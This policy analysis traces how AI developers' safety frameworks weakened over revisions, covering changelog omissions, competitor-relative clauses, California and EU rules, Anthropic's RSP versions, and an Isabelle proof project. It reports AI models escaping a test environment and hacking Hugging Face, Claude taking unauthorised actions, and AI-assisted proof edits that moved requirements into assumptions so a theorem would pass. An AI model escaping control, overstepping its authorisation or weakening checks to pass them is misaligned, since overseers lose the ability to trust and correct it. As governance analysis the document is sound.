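Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published none. Across the eight pairs, 252 of 392 material changes were silent on the strict reading (64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59 to 69%) and 118 on the lenient reading (30%). The two readings differ on 134 changes for which the developer named a type of commitment without saying what had happened to it. The rates also depend on how finely the text is divided. When Zhu grouped the changes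 by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Longer explanations did little to reduce the share of changes that developers left unmentioned. On the strict reading, the longest explanation, at about 14,000 words, omitted 67% of changes, while a 358-word explanation from Google DeepMind omitted 48%. The share omitted tended to be lower where developers listed more separate items, although eight pairs of versions are too few to be sure.

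A redline is a copy of a document with every edit marked. Only Anthropic publishes them. As a test, Zhu traced one redlined revision and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the accompanying prose omitted two. But a redline doesn't separate material edits from trivial ones, and readers have to work out for themselves whether each edit loosens the policy.

### Which way the commitments moved

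Zhu found 306 material changes over the twelve pairs, not counting newly added commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Such changes were the majority in nine pairs. The exceptions were DeepMind's version 3.1 (6 of 16 changes), Meta's second framework (11 of 24) and xAI's revision of December 2025 (1 of 4). The overall share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is excluded.

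The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added, 57 of them in Meta's second framework. With those included, about 48% of material changes were weakenings. The additions can't simply cancel the losses, because a new commitment saying what a developer "may" do doesn't make up for losing one that says what it "will" do. Still, some of these revisions made a framework longer and more demanding in places while loosening it in others. Zhu's rule for mixed changes also raises the 75% figure slightly. Without mixed changes, it is 70%.

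On the strict reading, weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings: 130 of 187 (70%) compared with 28 of 54 (52%). A gap that large would be unlikely if direction made no difference (p = 0.022). On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears (33% compared with 30%). Developers therefore left out weakenings altogether about as often as strengthenings, but when a commitment became weaker, they were more likely to mention that type of commitment without stating the direction of the change.

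Zhu considered whether this could happen unintentionally. The people who write a changelog may not see every edit, much as specialists at NASA could not see the sum of the anomalies they had accepted. That would make the record patchy, but it gives no reason for weakenings to be left out more often than other changes. A habit of publicizing additions more than losses would explain such a difference. Zhu doesn't infer a motive, and given the lenient result, the evidence for such a habit is modest.

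### How far to trust the coding

Only Zhu and a set of language models coded the changes. Models from Anthropic's Claude family assisted with the first pass, repeated it three times and did the later checks. Zhu, who had already written the codebook and formed the hypothesis, settled the disputed cases. Anthropic is one of the developers studied, so coding by other people, or at least by another company's models, would be a useful check.

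Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went, scoring 0.92 or more on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced a change, below the 0.667 that the scale's inventor recommends as a minimum even for tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced".

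The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is the least secure of the main results because it depends on that line. It remained after a re-examination of 249 disputed cases, in which the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64% but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The finding that most changes to existing commitments were weakenings seems much more secure. Zhu also had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether other industries explain their revisions any better.

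The main limitation for studying cumulative weakening is that Zhu compared each version only with the next one. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver have released just two versions each, so a single comparison covers their whole history. Anthropic has released nine, xAI five and DeepMind four, and Zhu never compared their first versions with their latest. Adding up the weakenings from each step would not give the total weakening, because the sum would include commitments that a developer weakened and later restored.

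Zhu also didn't weight the changes by importance, so deleting a committee's name counts the same as deleting a promise to pause. The study therefore doesn't measure how much any developer has relaxed its framework in total, although Zhu has released the files needed for a baseline check.

### What the small edits look like

Zhu printed the old and new wording of the changes discussed in the study. Here are four of them:

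| Revision | Earlier text | Later text | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, February to September 2025 | AI progress accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Accelerating "from historical rates" | Described its threshold definitions as "sharpened" |
| OpenAI, December 2023 to April 2025 | Will "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | None of the 12 changelog items mentions it |
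| Microsoft, February 2025 to February 2026 | Discuss improvements every six months | At least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Release requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of honesty | Unquantified criteria for acceptable risk | None |

The DeepMind edit concerns the point at which a model becomes dangerous because it speeds up AI research. The loss of "2020–2024" may matter most, because those dates set a fixed baseline, and "historical rates" leaves unclear which years to use. People usually notice the loss of "2x", but that figure was only an example. If AI progress sped up by 30% a year, after three years it would be about 2.2 times as fast as at the start, which is past the old example, but only 1.3 times as fast as the year before. The same edit changed "can or has been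 used" to "has been used", so a model no longer reaches the threshold merely by being capable of the speed-up.

Microsoft's edit is less alarming because its reviews are still regular. It went from reviewing its framework every six months to every twelve, and cited regulation when it made the change. California and the EU both now require developers to review their frameworks about once a year. A legal minimum can evidently give a company a reason to relax a stricter promise.

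Removing xAI's threshold probably did little direct harm, because a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would have passed. But outsiders could check the number, and xAI had said it planned to add thresholds based on other tests.

Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a framework file without changing its version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected spelling, but Meta made more significant changes when it replaced version 1.1 in early 2025. It deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, which excluded models that equal the current frontier without exceeding it. It also changed the trigger for withholding a model from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". Because both files were labeled version 1.1, a reviewer comparing that version with version 2 could have used either one.

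In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest 34%. xAI and DeepMind revised their frameworks during the project, and both revisions weakened commitments and lowered some of the scores.

xAI had committed to letting outside experts attack its safeguards to test them. In August 2025 it replaced this with a statement that it "may" give qualified outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and this too became "may". DeepMind had named three internal councils with responsibility for decisions and now referred to an "appropriate governance function". It had written that a model's safety case (the structured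 argument that the model is safe enough) "will be updated", which became "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can tighten its internal practice while simplifying the public document, and that some of the original commitments may have been badly calibrated. They complain that without a list of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change reflects learning or backsliding.

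For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Because the panel graded whole companies and didn't trace individual commitments, the index is better evidence of how experts see the trend than of its size. A company can also loosen some promises and still rise in the ranking. Meta moved from sixth place to fourth after publishing a new framework that replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models but also added 57 commitments.

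### Standards that depend on competitors

According to the Future of Life Institute, some of the companies that weakened their pause pledges made them depend on what competitors do. Such a clause lets a company lower its safety standard without amending its framework again.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, examined the idea behind these clauses. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to some baseline, such as a world without the model. Companies often measure it because total risk is very hard to estimate, but some use competitors' models as the baseline. In October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a framework referred to this approach explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

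OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Meta's first framework set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a similar model elsewhere could keep Meta's own below the threshold. DeepMind allows lower security for a model whose capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

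Developers added several of these clauses by amendment. OpenAI's December 2023 framework had no such clause, but the April 2025 version has a section on the subject. DeepMind added a sentence about it in its second version. The third version removed that sentence but, as Stelling and colleagues point out, allowed comparisons with competitors to inform release decisions.

There is a sensible argument for such clauses. If a rival's model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus, a company with an equally capable model achieves little by making it refuse, because anyone who wants the instructions can get them from the rival. The refusal still costs the company money and may annoy legitimate biologists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also noted that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

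Williams and colleagues reply that the argument depends on facts a company will rarely know. The company would have to assess a competitor's model and safeguards accurately, and companies already struggle to assess their own. Even with perfect information, the total risk from deliberate misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. The risk of accidents increases when a second company loosens its safeguards. If a model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, for example, a second model that does the same exposes another group of users. And if each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

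GovAI worries more broadly that the baseline will fall as rivals loosen their rules. This could happen quickly, if one careless company gives the others a justification for relaxing theirs, or gradually, through a series of small decisions. If ten companies in turn each raise total risk by 1%, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but total risk rises by about 10%. Williams and colleagues compare this gradual increase to a frog failing to notice the water heating up.

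OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer limits the fast version of the slide. If every company kept such a promise, none could let its safeguards fall below those of the least careful company, and a company without the promise would have to start the slide. The least careful company would still set the minimum, and the promise doesn't limit how far that minimum can drop.

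Checking a framework's text against a baseline would miss these changes, because competitors' actions change what the framework requires while its wording stays the same. To catch them, a reviewer would have to compare the safeguards a company uses with those it would have used when it first adopted the framework.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California began regulating revisions to safety frameworks on 1 January 2026, when SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI, took effect. Under section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. According to Zhu, the law does not define "material modification".

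Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Zhu reports that signatories must assess their safety frameworks at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update stating how and why the framework changed, and give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

California's law also allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. The fines give developers a stronger reason to keep their commitments, but may also encourage them to weaken those commitments. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can avoid a violation by amending the commitment first, as long as it publishes a justification.

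These duties haven't visibly improved disclosure so far. Among the revisions with an account that Zhu traced, the strict silent rate was 60% in the three from before 2026 and 67% in the five from 2026. These samples are too small to show that the law failed, and some of the difference probably comes from which companies happened to revise.

Even an excellent justification for a revision covers only that revision. Suppose a developer promises to retest a model whenever its training compute has doubled since the last test. The first revision raises the trigger to 3 times, the second to 4.5 and the third to 6.75. The developer publishes a justification each time, truthfully explaining why a 50% increase is reasonable, but never has to mention that the trigger is now more than three times as high as the original. A reader could find that out only by keeping the first version and comparing it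 with the fourth, and the duty to justify each revision doesn't require anyone to make that comparison.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. In the example, readers would see three entries marked "weakened" and could add up the steps. A second required list comparing the new version with the original version would be simpler. Old versions would also have to stay available, which they may not. Zhu could not retrieve three earlier versions of an Anthropic compliance document, although its changelog describes them.

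Outside auditors may not notice gradual weakening either. In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the other requires a state registry of auditors by 2029. The audits will assess whether a company's internal controls meet state law. But an auditor who checks a company against its current framework accepts every earlier relaxation as part of the standard, unless someone also asks for a comparison with older versions.

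California's requirement that developers justify revisions to their frameworks appears unchanged as of December 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches and that California still has to settle how detailed frameworks should be. In August, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 after two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training. Its request dealt with security and incidents and would not change the rules on revisions.

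*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its own framework that month. OpenAI had just disclosed preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The rewrite may well make the rules stricter. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). But a changelog that starts from the April 2025 version would not show the commitment to government access that OpenAI made in 2023.

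## One AI safety policy compared with its first version

Anthropic keeps old versions of its safety framework online, so anyone can do the baseline check that Zhu's study didn't include. The company published version 1.0 of the framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Version 3.4, the ninth version, took effect on 8 July 2026.

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. For each level, Anthropic had to put security measures in place before training a model and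 take further measures before releasing it.

### Five commitments in the main versions

The table below covers five commitments. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. *Effective compute* is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better methods.

| Commitment | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Versions 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) |
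|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safety measures fall behind | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels"; pause some training until security is ready | "delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| When to test | After "every 4x jump in effective compute" and every three months | After a 4x increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements | No compute trigger; a Risk Report "every 3-6 months", and extra analysis of significantly more capable models |
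| Security at ASL-3 | States "cannot steal them without significant expense" | "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", but not against states that specifically target Anthropic | "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" |
| Deleting weights | Executives decide "whether the level of danger merits deletion" | "we will delete model weights" if interim security is inadequate | None |
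| Outside review | Expert testing before an ASL-3 release, but no outside review of Anthropic's risk assessment | Anthropic will "solicit" feedback from outside experts | At least one outside reviewer publishes comments on a Risk Report if it covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions |

### The promise to pause

Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to pause training if a test showed warning signs of the next level and the required security wasn't ready. It then had to find out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, the company could write better tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic could not resume until it had defined that level and put the security measures in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause.

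Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made an interim measure the first response to a shortfall. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve a quicker or simpler substitute for the full ASL-3 safeguards, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, if it gave the same level of assurance. But Anthropic still promised not to train any model as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was ready, so the commitment to pause was weakened less than the phrase "reduce interim risk" suggests. Version 2.0 also reduced the promise about finances to setting "expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

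Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. The strictest safety standards went into the recommendations, which Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" alone. The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors, and the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two of them:

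- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

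Neither promise applies if several companies have highly capable models and one of them is careless, which is arguably when the danger is greatest. The first promise will also rarely apply if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is right that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" catch up.

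In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic had rejected this kind of comparison. The footnote allowed Anthropic to move a model to a lower safety level if society's defences improved or dangerous information became widely available, but not because other companies' models were dangerous. The exclusion was meant to avoid a "race to the bottom". In the 2026 appendix, Anthropic uses the same phrase to explain why it ties its promises to competitors' behaviour. The change was not entirely sudden. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues had already listed Anthropic among the companies whose frameworks referred to competitors' risks.

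Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed in April. Some readers had found the wording of version 3.0 unclear, so Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) called this a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy.

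### What two readers would conclude

A stepwise check of the April 2026 edit shows a new sentence about pausing, which a reader would count as neutral or a slight strengthening. A baseline check shows that the original commitment to pause has become a statement that the company would strongly consider pausing. Both results are correct, and Anthropic's description of the edit as a clarification was fair for that one step.

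In July 2026, the stepwise reader sees five changes in version 3.4. One relaxes an internal check by requiring Anthropic to show a completely unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Another tightens disclosure by requiring Anthropic to say when it has redacted something from the public version. The stepwise reader would probably call the update routine, while the baseline reader would conclude that Anthropic has given up a general promise to pause and now publishes much more about its risks.

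Anthropic makes it possible to compare its policy with either the first version or the previous one, but the aids it publishes mostly help with the second comparison. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. The company also publishes redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but its list of versions shows none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which changed more. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, though.

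### Promises that weakened in small steps

The security standard fits the pattern of cumulative weakening better than the pause does. In 2023 Anthropic promised that states could not steal an ASL-3 model's weights without significant expense. In 2024 it excluded from the standard state programmes that specifically targeted the company, along with highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025 it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

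Anthropic justified the 2025 amendment by arguing that the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It said this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, than through theft of the model. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

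The rules on testing changed less visibly. Version 1.0 required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold safety buffer so that the warning tests should trip well before a model became dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, for example, its tests should trip at 100. A model just under 100 would pass, and its next test would come at just under 400, still well short of 600. In version 2.0 Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but dropped the required buffer, because it didn't think anyone could yet predict capabilities well enough to set one. A reader who compared only the intervals would see no change, but testing at that interval no longer guaranteed that a model would be tested again before it became dangerous.

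Anthropic also extended the time between tests from three months to six. It disclosed that it had just finished a round of tests three days late and that one set of tests hadn't been designed to establish the buffer. In both cases, it relaxed a rule after failing to meet it. Anthropic argued that the three-month deadline had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. That may well be true, and the company deserves some credit for voluntarily admitting the failures.

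Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped another promise from 2023, which was to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. Anthropic replaced it with a promise to reconsider its whole list of dangerous capabilities whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The policy's changelog records both changes. The summary on Anthropic's website calls the revision "minor updates" and mentions only the new promise, so someone who read only the summary would not have learned that the old one was dropped.

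In 2026 Anthropic redefined "highly capable" twice in less than five months. The definition helps determine when the promises to delay apply and when an outside reviewer must comment. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic replaced the 2018–2024 rate with the rate it would expect if AI weren't contributing significantly to AI research. That version also required AI to be a plausible cause of the doubling, such that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". By version 3.4, Anthropic had changed "could lead" to "seems likely to lead" and decided that the threshold wouldn't be met while overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

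The later wording makes the threshold harder to meet, which relaxes the rule. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Comparing a policy only with its first version can miss the loss of protections added later, such as the requirement to delete model weights. In version 1.0, executives only had to consider deletion if a model passed the next safety level during training. Version 2.0 made deletion mandatory if the company couldn't secure a model adequately. By 2026 the policy had no deletion clause. A comparison with version 1.0 would show only that executives no longer had to consider deletion, not that a mandatory requirement had been removed. The rule that Feng and colleagues tested for medical software, which compares each candidate with every approved version, would have detected that loss.

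### The largest change came all at once

Anthropic removed most of the pause commitment in February 2026, in a revision it called a comprehensive rewrite, and published a long explanation the same day. Anyone who compared version 3.0 with version 2.2 would have seen that the company no longer promised to meet its safety standards regardless of what competitors did. Checking each version against the previous one would have caught this change, and a limit on the number or size of small amendments would have been irrelevant.

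Several things also became stricter in the 2026 versions:

- Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. It has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.
- It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals against which it grades itself in public. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic promises to try not to lower one simply because it can't meet it.
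- If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those of competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The Trust is an outside body with the power to appoint directors.
- Since version 3.2, the Trust can also ask for an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers.

The Roadmap has produced at least one result. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

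These additions mostly require Anthropic to explain what it is doing, whereas the older commitments limited what it could do. A Risk Report could reveal a serious danger without requiring the company to stop. Disclosure can still restrain a company, but only if the employees, customers or governments who read the reports act on them.

### The dispute over version 3.0

In its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that parts of the original plan had worked. It said it had built better filters against weapons-related requests because it needed to meet ASL-3, and that it had met ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

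Other parts of the policy had not worked. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. Yet passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had also shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth.

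A single company might also be unable to reach the higher safety levels at all. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen".

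Anthropic also considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That choice counts in its favour, because outsiders would have found a lax definition much harder to notice than an open rewrite.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, argued that the first version was always meant to be revised and that people should judge the changes on their merits. Version 1.0 supports the first claim. In it, Anthropic wrote that the policy would "evolve over time" and set out a procedure for updates, in which the board approves changes after consulting the Trust.

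But version 1.0 also said that most updates would be incremental, such as a new safety level or a small change to the tests. Anthropic could imagine a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would then consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have expected revisions but still assumed that Anthropic would not drop its general promise to pause unless such an emergency arose.

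The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz and commenters on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, objected that people had relied on the earlier promise. Judging the new policy on its merits doesn't fully answer them. Somebody who joined Anthropic in 2023 because it had promised to pause can't go back and remake that decision, however good the later reasons for dropping the promise. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is hard for the company. If the company reconsiders the promise whenever pausing gets harder, outsiders should treat it as a statement of current intentions.

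Anthropic's account of its hiring suggests that people make career decisions based on what the company says it does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. This puts pressure on competitors to adopt the practice too.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gave the revision a mixed verdict, which seems about right. The argument from competition is strongest for the highest levels, where no company can currently meet the standard alone. It is a weaker reason to remove the general promise before a careless rival had forced that decision. Anthropic could have kept the promise, added an exception for that case, and required itself to publish the evidence whenever it used the exception. Anthropic's defenders could fairly reply that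 making a promise with an exception the company fully expects to use would mislead people more than openly withdrawing the promise.

### Anthropic paused anyway

Anthropic has stopped training models at least twice since it gave up the original commitment. In the summer of 2026 it halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

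On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of security and alignment than the company had at the time, and no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

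This closely resembles version 1.0's requirement to set a standard for the next model and wait if the company didn't yet meet it. Anthropic showed more caution than the text of its policy alone would have led a reader to predict. The six-week delay was also significant, because a company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about half its lead by waiting that long.

Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. If Anthropic had resumed training after two weeks, it would have contradicted a recent public statement but probably not violated its policy. Under version 1.0, resuming before the required security was ready would have violated the policy. Employees could have reported the violation, and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have had to explain it to the board.

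In a financial filing on 10 November, Anthropic reported that it had met the policy's main threshold, for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did so four months after version 3.4, despite that version's tighter wording. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier, Anthropic had judged with some uncertainty that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole, but they leave unclear when the duties attached to "highly capable" models begin.

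Amodei hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time. If Anthropic writes a duty to delay training into the next version of its policy, the duty will look new to anyone comparing that version with the one before it, but a comparison with the first version will show that it restores at least part of an old commitment.

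## A machine-checked specification that weakened edit by edit

Careful readers can disagree about whether an edit to Anthropic's policy weakened it, because ordinary English is imprecise. A formal specification leaves less room for disagreement, and a computer can check every proof about it. Yet one small formal specification became weaker over dozens of versions, and the computer correctly accepted the result.

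### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user writes definitions, states a theorem as a list of assumptions and a conclusion, and supplies a proof. In Isabelle, a small core program called the kernel accepts the theorem only if every step of the proof follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier theorems. The kernel rejects a wrong proof whether a person or an AI model found it.

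Unfinished proofs are easy to find by searching the files for "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept a theorem without a proof, and "oops", which abandons an attempt. A changed theorem is harder to notice. Suppose a file states that if the pump works, the tank never overflows. Somebody who can't prove this adds a second assumption, that the tank never overflows. The theorem now has a one-line proof, which Isabelle correctly accepts, but it no longer establishes anything about the pump.

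The kernel checks only the version of the file it receives and has no record of earlier versions. The same is true of the verifier in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI.

### Two water tanks and sixteen files

Jim Woodcock, Gabriel Leite, Augusto Sampaio and Ran Wei describe a real case in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, from August 2026. Their project concerned a small control system based on a 2001 design. A pump fills an upper tank, which drains into a lower one, which drains away. At regular intervals a controller reads the water levels and sets the pump, aiming to keep the lower tank near a target level. It has to meet four requirements:

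- **Safety:** neither tank overflows.
- **Settling:** after the target changes, the water reaches a steady region near it within a fixed time.
- **Tracking:** the water stays in that region as long as the target stays the same.
- **Availability:** the system behaves acceptably for enough of the time over which someone observes it.

The team started with nine Isabelle files containing the definitions, the main theorem statements and ten unfinished proofs. They asked ChatGPT for proofs, tried its suggestions in disposable copies, and used Isabelle's error messages to guide the next attempt. The archive holds 59 distinct versions, of which 23 were stable and 36 broken. Often the problem was in the text surrounding the proof, where a term was undefined or a statement needed rewording. Nothing protected that text at this stage, so an attempt to fix a proof could also change the theorem.

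The project eventually grew to sixteen files and about 6,250 lines. Isabelle accepted all of it, and it contained no "sorry" or "oops".

### What the audit found

The team then did a baseline check. The original files had 100 named declarations, such as definitions and theorems. Software matched each one to its later counterpart, and the researchers read every case that was not identical. They found that 84 declarations had the same formal content as before and 16 had changed:

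| Part of the specification | Declarations changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder terms | 4 | Gave a meaning to terms that the first version had left undefined |
| Tanks and their assumptions | 4 | Made the argument sounder, but for a narrower range of conditions |
| Safety limit | 6 | Changed "strictly below capacity" to "at or below capacity", and limited the safety requirement to times from zero onwards |
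| Overall guarantee | 2 | Moved settling, tracking and availability into the assumptions |

Some of these changes were necessary. For example, the first version used a term for water levels that obey the equations of flow without stating the equations, so someone had to add them. Several proofs also needed conditions missing from the original statements. The figure of 16 in 100 therefore counts changes to examine and does not measure damage. The team proved six of the ten unfinished theorems exactly as first stated and three after rewording them. The tenth, the overall guarantee, remained unproved in its original form.

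They call this process *theory drift*: an accumulation of edits, each accepted individually, that changes the task without anybody deciding to change it.

The overall guarantee suffered most. In simplified form, the theorem changed like this:

| | First version | Sixteen-file version |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | The settings are admissible, and the controller and tanks produced this run | The settings are admissible, and this run meets the settling, tracking and availability requirements |
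| Concludes | The run meets all four requirements | The run meets all four requirements |

The later version of the theorem assumed three of the four requirements, so only safety needed a proof. The theorem's name and conclusion hadn't changed, so someone who compared only the conclusions would have missed the difference. The files also exported the result under a name that included "end to end assurance", so a reader could easily infer that the team had proved all four requirements.

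The change at the tank's capacity also affected the monitor, the part of the system that warns of trouble. Under the new definition, the monitor reports no problem when a tank is exactly full. Because the requirement and the monitor changed together, they still matched, and a check for internal consistency would have passed.

The definition of a possible run had a subtler problem. It admitted any series of observations, as long as the system could reach each one individually. For example, a tank could be almost empty at one moment and almost full at the next. The team treated this as a change of meaning that somebody still had to connect to the real controller.

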